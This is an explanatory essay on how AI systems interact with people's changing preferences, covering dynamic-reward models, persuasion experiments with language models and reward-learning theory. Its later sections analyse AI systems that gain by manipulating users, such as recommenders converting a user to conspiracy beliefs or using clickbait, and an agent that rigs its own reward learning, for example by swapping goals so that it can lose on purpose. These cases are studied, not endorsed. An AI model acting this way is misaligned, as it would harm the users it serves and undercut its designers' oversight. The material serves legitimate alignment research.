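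Carroll and colleagues make this reply in general form. In the enlarged model, one step runs from the state $(s_t, \theta_t)$ to $(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$, and its value may differ depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. If the model is read as an instruction to use $\theta_t$, that is already a decision to follow whatever the person wants at the time. If it is read as leaving the choice open, it gives no guidance. Either way, weighing one self's judgment against another's is a normative choice. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes one way to make it, which is to weight the values of past, present and future selves.

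Two examples from Carroll and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. In the first, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. As he is now, he scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he would score being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Verdict that scores each step | Always show them | Never show them |
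|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the time | 100 | 30 |
| Bob's as he is now | −300 | 30 |
| Bob's as a believer | 300 | −300 |

Each row is a legitimate fixed reward function over an enlarged state, and they disagree about what the AI should do.

In the second example, Diana lies on the couch scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want to be nudged while she is tired. Once she is full of energy, she does, and she also approves of being nudged when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with Bob as he is now and with Diana as she becomes, so no rule that uses only the numbers can give the answer that seems right in both cases.

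A defender can reply that the numbers leave out what matters, such as whether the influence worked through falsehoods or through exercise. That is a good answer, and a designer could add those facts to the state. But the designer must then decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, and cannot derive that from the mathematics.

### Experiences that nobody can score in advance

So far, each version of the person has had a definite preference. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) argues that for some choices, a person has no such preference beforehand. Her small-scale example is choosing breakfast in Thailand between pineapple, which you know and like, and durian, which you have never tasted. Some people find durian repulsive and others call it the king of fruits, and no description will tell you how it tastes to you. Paul says the utility of eating the durian is,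 in a sense, "not defined", so you cannot choose based on which taste you prefer.

Paul's larger case is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say that life has never been better, but they are judging with the preferences they have as vampires. She thinks that having a first child, or a deaf person's decision about a cochlear implant, can have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes core features of you, such as your main preferences. Tasting durian is only epistemically transformative, while becoming a vampire is both.

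The fixed model handles the durian case well. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone has enjoyed looking into, though no one can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that someone who decides this way is not choosing based on what the experience will be like for her, and that a choice about her own life should rest on values she has assigned herself. This objection matters less for an assistant choosing breakfast than for a person deciding whether to have a child, because the assistant doesn't choose by imagining the taste. It can treat Alice's liking for durian as a fixed but unknown number, as in the assistive bandit, and offer her a small piece.

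The AI still has to know whose experience is relevant. In an example by Sarah Moss, half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one cannot assume that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50%.

Statistics help less in the vampire case. Universal enthusiasm among converts is excellent evidence of how you would feel afterwards, but like the 7.6 for Alice's burger, it reflects only preferences after the change. Extrapolation has the same problem. If only vampires can know what being a vampire is like, a fully informed version of you would have to be a vampire, so its judgment would also come from after the change.

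### The aspirant

In Paul's cases, the change happens to a person after she chooses. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work to change what they value. Suppose Alice takes a class in music appreciation. Symphonies bore her, but she suspects she is missing something in them and wants to become someone who hears it. Unlike Stigler and Becker's listener, who has valued music appreciation from the start and lacks only the skill, Callard's aspirant does not yet value it, or values it only faintly. She acts on reasons that she expects to understand properly later.

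The defender can say that Alice has a fixed higher-order preference to become a music lover. This gives her assistant a reason to keep playing the symphony even though she is yawning, which a system that learned only from her yawns would miss. But her aim will become clearer, and may shift, as she learns. She might discover that she cares about singing in a choir and not about symphonies, and her present preference does not settle whether that would count as success.

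The defender could instead propose a more general fixed preference, such as a desire for pleasure. No later taste could conflict with that desire, because it would explain a love of symphonies, choirs or burgers equally well. For the same reason, the assistant cannot use it to decide whether to turn the music off.

### Sour grapes

A preference can also shift because an option is out of reach, as when the fox in the fable cannot get at some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation and says it happens without the person's awareness, unlike a deliberate effort to make the best of things.

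Suppose the only restaurant that delivers to Alice's street sells burgers, and after a year she no longer wants salad. A designer can add the list of available meals to the state, and a fixed function can then give salad a low score whenever nobody delivers it. This function predicts her orders correctly. But it also rates her situation as satisfactory, so an assistant that maximizes it will have little reason to find her a restaurant that delivers salads.

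Elster suggests distinguishing adaptation from learning by checking whether the preference reverses when the option becomes available. If Alice wants salad again within a week of a salad bar opening, she had adapted to not having it. If she had learned that salads bore her, the opening would make no difference. The defender can use this test to define Alice's fixed preference as what she would want if everything were on offer. That seems reasonable for salad, but less convincing for someone who gave up hope of becoming a concert pianist, came to love teaching, and would feel the old longing again if an orchestra invited them to play. Treating that longing as the true preference again favours one state of the person over another.

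### Answers that the question helps to create

All these cases assume that a person in a given state has a preference and that a careful question will reveal it. Some psychologists think that people often put their preferences together while answering, so that asking helps form the preference. Kanwal and Tran report from this research that people's preferences vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

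Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates, a computer trackball and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each item for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw decided which of a student's answers would count towards an actual purchase, and the procedure gave students no reason to misstate their limit.

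Students with higher digits offered more for every product, even though the digits are meaningless. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Although the prices were arbitrary, their order made sense, since more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball.

The size of this effect is doubtful. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation with ordinary goods in 2012 and found only very weak effects. A defender of fixed preferences can also argue that the stable ordering is the real preference and the price is noise around it.

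That reply does not work for an older, more robust finding. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles. In one pair, the first gamble had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two are worth almost the same. When people chose between such gambles, they often took the safer one, but when they named a selling price, they asked more for the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer gamble. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it.

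Here the person's ordering of the gambles depends on the question. A designer can add the type of question to the state, and a fixed function will then describe both answers. But that function does not determine which gamble to buy for someone who has not been asked anything. This problem probably arises only with unfamiliar or closely matched options, since Alice will dislike coriander however the question is worded.

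### A fixed function that someone has to write

The defender is right about the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole history of states, actions and preferences can be turned into a fixed reward function. Write ξ for the history and U(ξ) for its score, and let the enlarged state contain everything that has happened so far. The AI then earns nothing until the last of the T steps, when it receives the whole score at once:

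$$r_0 = r_1 = \dots = r_{T-2} = 0, \qquad r_{T-1} = U(\xi)$$

Every history then has the same total as before, so the same policies are best. A designer who has chosen U can therefore use any method built for fixed rewards. But the proof takes U as given, so it holds equally for a U that serves Bob and for one whose best policies turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

Even if such a function exists, an AI may not be able to observe it. With two possible meals and two possible values of θ, a run of 20 meals has 4<sup>20</sup>, or about a trillion, possible histories, and Alice will live through only one. Unless the designer assumes some simpler structure, that history gives no evidence about how to score the rest.

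Perhaps the defender's best answer is that everyone faces this problem. A dynamic-reward model also gives no recommendation until somebody chooses U, and Carroll and colleagues accept this. Their more modest claim is that keeping the different values of θ visible lets designers ask what one version of a person thinks about another. Alice, before any soothing, may have a strong opinion about a future in which she is contentedly manipulated. A single score can include that opinion, but nobody could tell from the score whether it does.

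Often there is no such conflict, and the defence succeeds. Alice would agree, whether hungry or full, that a second dinner straight after the first is worth very little. She would want someone to correct her false belief about the burger, and would be glad of it afterwards. Adding hunger and beliefs to the state handles these cases well because it lets the assistant learn from her choices across many moods and days.

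Rewriting a changing preference as a fixed one hides something only when versions of Alice disagree about what should happen to her. In that case, a developer who says that an assistant serves fixed preferences over an enlarged state should be able to say what score the assistant gives to the contented Alice and her burger. The developer can't infer that score from her orders, which show only what she chooses at each θ. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because she will answer according to the preferences she has that day.

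## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

So far, we have assumed that the assistant can change Alice's θ. Researchers have tested something close to this by randomly assigning people to talk with an AI that either argues for a position or chats about an unrelated subject. Drift and noise affect both groups, so the difference between them measures the AI's influence.

These experiments usually measured something narrower than what a person wants. Some measured a belief, such as whether a conspiracy exists. Others measured an attitude, such as support for or opposition to a policy, or a choice, such as giving money away. A change in values should show up in many situations and last.

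### Early experiments

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them had a writing assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set it to favour one side without telling the participants. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant praised social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, but the task took only six minutes.

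Few participants noticed the bias. Even when the assistant contradicted their own opinion, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced. The bias affected their posts from the first sentence, so it doesn't seem to have worked by gradually persuading them with good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

The study measured participants' attitude once, shortly after the task. The researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand because people might then have stuck to their answers. At the end, they asked participants what they had thought before they started, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. So if an assistant has influenced Alice, her answer about what she used to want may also reflect that influence.

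Conspiracy theories looked like a harder test, since many psychologists thought belief in them resisted evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo received this description and the person's confidence in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, then argued against the theory for three rounds. The conversation took about eight minutes, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the figures first published, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and 12.3 points more in another, a reduction of about 20%. The researchers contacted participants in the first study again after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound.

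The exact figures need some care because the journal issued an expression of concern, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In a news release from the journal's publisher, Phelan describes inconsistencies in how the researchers screened participants, and extra rows that a code-merging error added to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. They still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

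### Does it help to know the person?

Value learning gives an AI system knowledge about people that could help it persuade them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether such knowledge helps. They had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The debates took about ten minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 just before and after.

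With the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81%, compared with a human opponent who lacked it. Those odds mean that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over a human was 22%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −16% to +77%, so it may have had no advantage.

The researchers originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. In their 2026 *Author Correction*, they traced this to a calculation error and changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an AI becomes more persuasive by knowing more about its user, but it doesn't rule this out either, because the groups were small and six facts from a form are much less than an assistant could learn in months of conversation.

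In every condition except the one with the informed AI, participants tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side the researchers had told them to argue. Making a case may have influenced them more than hearing the case against it, which would fit the finding that people's opinions followed what they wrote with a biased assistant.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four much larger experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about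 a neutral subject. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders moved people compared with that control, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
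| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had done paid research on the issues and competed for cash prizes. In coaching, they practised against the AI and read what it would have written in their place. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded people more.

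Accuracy mattered little, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If Alice's assistant made many claims about burgers, she might well feel better informed whether or not they were true.

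In the fourth experiment, people talked with the AI or a canvasser and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The sums are small, but people gave up real money, so the AI changed more than their questionnaire answers.

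### What is left after ten months

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Of the 4,055 people in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. About four and a half months after their conversations, people from the fourth experiment received another £1 to keep or give away, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

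About a seventh of the AI's effect on attitudes remained at the follow-up. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the AI's lead over the human persuaders held after they adjusted for people who did not respond. An effect that lasts for months is also hard to explain as participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

It is unclear why the effect of the conspiracy dialogues showed no decay after two months. Two months may be too soon to see decay, or refuting a specific factual belief may have a more lasting effect than changing an opinion about policy, since policy issues keep coming up in the news. The studies differ in too many ways to tell.

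A remaining shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale is small for one conversation, and these data don't show what daily use would do. One conversation a month would add up to about 23 points in a year if each left another 1.9 points, but the total might stay near 2 if later conversations only repeated the first. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future studies test repeated conversations. They also note that people outside a paid study rarely spend 14 minutes attending to an argument, and that how often a message reaches people can matter more than how persuasive it is.

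### Changed beliefs and changed wants

These experiments don't clearly show that anyone's values changed. Much of the AI's influence could have worked like the news about the burger's recipe, which changed Alice's beliefs but not how much she cared about health. An AI might turn someone against a tax by convincing her that it eliminates jobs, without changing how much she cares about jobs. To distinguish changes in beliefs from changes in values, researchers would have to ask her separately how many jobs she thinks the tax eliminates and how many she would give up for the revenue.

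The same doubt applies to the donations. The researchers told the AI to give facts about what a donation achieves. People who already wanted to help children would give more, without wanting anything new, if they came to believe that 50 pence would do more good than they had thought.

But people may not have simply been updating their beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that readers may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Their attitudes could then shift with little change in their factual beliefs or in what they care about.

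In some experiments, talking to an AI seems to have changed more than a single belief. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published an experiment with 1,224 adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory with some of them. Their belief in it fell, and those who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. This change in attitude may still depend on the change in belief. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, a New Atlas article, describes later experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about two recent attacks on political figures. The results suggest that one conversation might also make people less receptive to conspiracy theories about future events. If this holds up, the AI changed something more general, though closer to a habit of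 judging evidence than to a value.

Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Landes, Francis and Everett in which AI advice changed people's moral stance. Its title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, suggests that people sometimes let AI judge right and wrong for them. Such judgements are closer to values than views on tax are, but someone can follow advice on one dilemma without changing their general standards.

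An AI can also change behaviour without arguing for anything. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which automated agents in a social network encouraged certain pairs of people to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the network. People may have cooperated more because they met more cooperative partners, without coming to value cooperation more.

Abstract values are probably the hardest of these to change. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that they persist over long periods and that generations differ partly because of conditions early in life. Fifteen minutes of text is unlikely to change them, and a survey about one policy would be unlikely to detect it if it did. Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly enough that every shift in this section counts as influence. If "what people want" refers only to values, the evidence supports a much weaker conclusion.

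### Criteria drift

Judging an AI's answers can change people's standards for a good answer. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes earlier work by Shankar and colleagues, who named this effect "criteria drift".

Suppose Alice compares dinner menus so that her assistant can learn what she likes. She starts by rewarding anything healthy. After twenty menus she notices that every healthy one is cold, and begins to prefer hot food. As with her ten healthy and ten fast-food meals, the later choices would cancel the earlier ones in a model with a fixed θ. She would have given different ratings if she had seen hot menus from the start. Selecting which menus to show her, even just to learn efficiently, therefore also determines some of the experiences that form her standard.

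Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models, and they described a cycle with no clear end. Users kept producing cases that nobody had anticipated, and the developers kept adding rules to the prompt, the written instructions that tell the model how to behave. One had spent two months doing little else. For example, the operators of a small online forum might want a moderation system to allow playful slang, but only find out where they draw the line when they see it delete a joke.

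Lee and Kahng built a tool for this process and tested it with 16 people. It finds inputs where the current instructions are likely to fail, has the user explain what is wrong with the output and why, and generates similar cases for the user to label. It uses the answers to revise the prompt and add to a set of tests. Compared with people using a simpler tool, participants wrote more detailed instructions with clearer boundaries, and the model's behaviour changed more consistently.

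Here both sides change in response to each other, because the output prompts the person to refine her standard and her refined standard changes the next output. However, the study measured how well the model matched the policy participants intended, so it can't show whether their intentions changed. The forum operators may have always disliked cruelty and merely worked out which jokes are cruel, or reading two hundred jokes may have made them more tolerant.

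A simple check would be to have people judge their first examples again at the end. A comparison group would judge the same examples at the same two times, without seeing any outputs in between. If the first group revised more of its judgements, the outputs probably caused the difference. Asking people to explain their revisions could suggest whether they had noticed something new or come to care about different things, though people don't always know why they changed their minds.

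### Testing for two-way change

A short conversation with an AI can change what people believe, which policies they support and how much they give to charity. None of these studies shows sustained two-way change in values, and the persuasion experiments were not designed to detect it. GPT-4 tailored its arguments to each believer's reasons, but the researchers had set its aim beforehand, and nothing the believer said could change it. An assistant that tries to serve its user and has no instruction to persuade might influence them less, or in a different direction.

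In the loop that Tomašev and colleagues simulated, an assistant pulls a user towards its own record of what she used to value. They cite the studies of co-writing, personalised debate and conspiracy beliefs as evidence that AI influences its users. In those experiments, however, the AI pulled people towards a position that the researchers had chosen, so the results don't show that a personal assistant will hold a user to her old opinions.

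The size of the pull is also uncertain. In the earlier example with invented numbers, Alice closed a quarter of the gap between her θ and the assistant's estimate in each round. For someone who begins at 50 on a policy question, a shift of 12.9 points closes about a quarter of the gap to full agreement. Ten months later, the 1.9 points that remain would be about 4% of that gap. A model based on the immediate effect alone would greatly exaggerate the lasting effect of a single conversation.

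A direct test would take months. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups: one with an assistant that keeps updating its estimates of their values, one with an assistant whose estimates are frozen after the first week, and one with no assistant. They would measure everyone's values each month and record both assistants' estimates. If people with the frozen assistant changed less than people without one, that would be evidence that outdated estimates limit how much people's values change. If people with the updating assistant changed in the same way as people without one, and the estimates only followed those changes, the assistant would be tracking drift that happens without it. Co-evolution would require the updating assistant's estimates to affect people's later values, and those values to affect the next estimates.

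## Why an AI may gain from changing a person's preferences

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which way to influence people. An AI can also change what a person wants without being told to, if the changed person gives it a higher score. Whether it does depends largely on whether the person's earlier or later preferences determine the score, and on how far ahead the AI plans.

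### The dynamic-reward model

An ordinary decision model has situations, actions, a rule for what happens next and one reward function. In the dynamic-reward model, Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

S is the set of situations and A is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ contains every reward parameter that the person could come to have under some policy, so it excludes the preferences of a wiser self she could never become. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the number that a person with parameter θ would give to a step, whether or not she has that θ when the step happens. In practice, it would be whatever a reward-learning method returned if someone ran it on her while she had θ.

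The rule for what happens next covers the person as well as the world:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next θ, given the present situation, the present θ and the AI's action. In the assistance game, θ could not change, but here the next θ can depend on the AI's action, which makes influence possible.

### Influence and influence incentives

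To say that an AI changed someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the AI does nothing at every step. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the course of a person's preferences over H steps. A policy π influences her if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

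The comparison is between whole courses of preference over time, so preventing a change also counts as influence. If Alice's θ would have drifted from 0.8 to 0.4 on its own and the assistant keeps it at 0.8, the assistant has influenced her even though her θ never changed.

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. If even one optimal policy did not influence her, a designer could choose that policy without doing worse on the objective.

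Under this definition, an AI can have an influence incentive without gaining from the change itself. Suppose a designer rewards Alice's assistant only for variety. Under every best policy, the assistant serves her dozens of unfamiliar dishes, and her tastes broaden as a result. This counts as an influence incentive, although her new tastes earn the assistant nothing. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad definition because accidental influence can also do harm. They contrast it with a narrower one by Everitt and colleagues, under which an incentive exists only if control over a person's preferences would itself affect the AI's score. The difference matters when a designer tries to keep an AI unaware, during training, that it can change people. This may remove deliberate influence, but accidental influence remains.

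Inaction is easy to define for an assistant that can stay silent, but harder for a news feed, which has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a feed ranked by readers' votes would probably show it anyway. They admit this is somewhat arbitrary. Depending on what counts as inaction, the same feed could be judged to influence its readers or to leave them alone.

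### Scoring each step by present preferences

A natural objective is to score every step by the preferences the person has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, one of eight objectives they compare:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here ξ is everything that happens over the H steps. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks already optimise something close to this objective. Each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, and the system adds up the clicks.

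For example, an AI could turn a person named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video it shows him scores −100, and each later one scores 100. If the AI leaves him alone from the start, each step scores 10.

| Planning horizon | Show him videos at every step | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 4 steps | 200 | 40 |

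Over H steps, showing him the videos earns 100H − 200 and leaving him alone earns 10H, so showing him the videos earns more when H is three or more. Mixed plans don't help. With three steps, waiting for one and then showing him two videos earns only 10, and stopping after he has become a believer loses 100. For any horizon of three or more steps, the only optimal policy is to convert him at once and keep him converted, so real-time reward creates an influence incentive. The first video lowers reward initially but lets later videos earn more, so the AI has a reason to convert him even though nobody gave it that goal.

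Someone who trusts real-time reward could accept the result, reasoning that Bob is better off as a believer and that his initial discomfort was worth it. But this assumes that a score of 100 from one version of Bob means ten times as much as a score of 10 from another. Carroll and colleagues give a case where that assumption has an odd result. The person starts in her original state, the AI's action moves her to a changed state, and inaction moves her back.

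| | The AI acts | The AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score in her original state | 0 | 5 |
| Score in her changed state | 20 | 25 |

In both states, she would rather the AI did nothing. Over three steps, an AI that never acts earns 15, while one that acts twice and then does nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours the second AI, which earns more by moving her to a state in which she gives everything a higher score.

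The original Bob might try to protect himself by objecting more strongly. Suppose the AI plans ten steps ahead and he scores the first video at −1,000. The nine later videos total only 900, so the AI does better to leave him alone. But if the converted Bob scores each of those videos at 200, they total 1,800, and the AI does better to influence him. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest between the two never settles. The original Bob's scores protect him only if they happen to be large enough, and to choose them he would have to know how far ahead the AI plans.

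### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the wider pattern that Bob's case belongs to. It covers a finite model in which a person has two possible reward parameters, the original $\theta_a$ and a changed $\theta_b$. Nothing happens by chance, the AI can cause the change, and the change is permanent. Bob falls just outside these conditions because he goes back to his old self if the videos stop. The theorem compares values of $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$, the average real-time reward per step over an endless run when the AI follows $\pi$, starting in situation $s$ with a person whose parameter is $\theta$.

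Let $s_0$ be the starting situation and $s'$ the situation just after the change. Let $\Pi_a$ be the set of policies that never bring the change about. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive ε,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_b) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_a} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_a) > \epsilon.$$

Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original person ever could be, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change her. Any reward lost in changing her is lost only once, while the gain of more than ε per step keeps adding up.

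Suppose that ten burger dinners in a row would permanently move Alice's θ from 0.8 to 0, and that nothing else could change it. At 0.8, a salad is worth 7.8 to her and a burger 3.4. At 0, a burger is worth 9. Serving salads for H dinners gives a total of 7.8H. Serving only burgers gives 34 for the first ten dinners and 9 for each one after that, or 9H − 56. The burger total is higher once H reaches 47. An assistant planning one month ahead would therefore serve her salads, while one planning two months ahead would serve burgers from the start and change her tastes in the first ten days.

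The theorem applies to good changes as well as bad ones. A piano teacher who puts a child through a dull year of scales, expecting decades of enjoyment, meets the same condition. The theorem also concerns the best policies, which a real system may never find. For example, an assistant that never serves ten burgers in a row won't learn what effect that has.

### When a short horizon is the problem

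Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to argue that optimizing over a short horizon is not necessarily safest. Clickbait gets more engagement than news at first but leaves users disillusioned with everything the feed recommends. They read θ broadly, so they count this disillusionment as a change in the reward function, although many people would call it a loss of trust.

In an invented example, a feed earns 8 for showing a trusting user clickbait and 5 for showing her a news story. Clickbait disillusions her, after which the feed earns 0 for clickbait and 1 for news, but one honest story restores her trust. A feed that looks only one step ahead alternates between clickbait and news, earning 45 over ten steps, while showing news at every step would earn 50.

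A feed that plans two steps ahead avoids this. News followed by clickbait earns 13 and clickbait followed by news earns 9, so it starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan after every story, it never shows the clickbait, because each new plan also starts with news. But if it plans all ten steps with the tenth as the last, it shows nine news stories and then clickbait, for a total of 53, because losing trust at the last step can't reduce later earnings.

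Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the approach worked. They also warn that a longer horizon makes other kinds of influence possible. A system that optimizes over months can learn a plan that takes weeks, such as building up an addictive habit, which a system that optimizes only one step ahead can't learn.

A horizon of two steps would be safe for both Bob and the news reader, because converting Bob yields a higher total only from three steps on. But this depends on the particular scores. If Bob scored the first video at −50 instead of −100, two steps of videos would total 50, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. A platform serving both users would then have no safe horizon, because it would show the reader clickbait at a horizon of one step and convert Bob at any longer one.

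Carroll and colleagues construct one case in which influencing the person is best only for planning horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and another in which it is best whenever the number of steps is odd. These cases are contrived, but they show that neither longer nor shorter horizons are always safer. Shortening the horizon can also prevent influence that would be welcome. For example, a tutor that plans one answer at a time can't plan a course.

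Designers may not know what planning horizon they have chosen. For example, a video feed might always pick the video with the longest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. It looks short-sighted because it compares single videos, but its predictions come from sessions that an earlier version of the feed ran. Once developers retrain it on sessions from the improved feed, the predictions reflect the better choices it will make later, and picking the top video becomes a better long-term plan than before. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real predictions are less accurate and audiences change, so how closely actual feeds approach this policy is an open question.

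### Learning processes that an AI cannot steer

The horizon is an unreliable safeguard, so a designer might instead change what the AI learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when an AI can steer the reward function it is still learning towards one that is easier to satisfy.

Their running example is a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopt whichever goal the parent names. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. The child therefore does better if the parent says "banker".

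A learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule η links possible worlds μ to reward functions so that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

where ξ is now the AI's prior over worlds. In other words, facts about the world settle what the AI should want, and its actions affect only how much it finds out about those facts. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, which means that the average reward function the AI expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.

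Which condition holds for the child depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | The learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the last case the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and so learns nothing. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever goal results. The child still asks her, because a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available to a doctor. Yet the penalty makes this choice worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to a sure loss of this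 kind.

The middle case can still be harmful, even though the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. In a chess example, a coin decides whether an AI plays white or black, and normally the AI's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. It is still equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI makes the swap.

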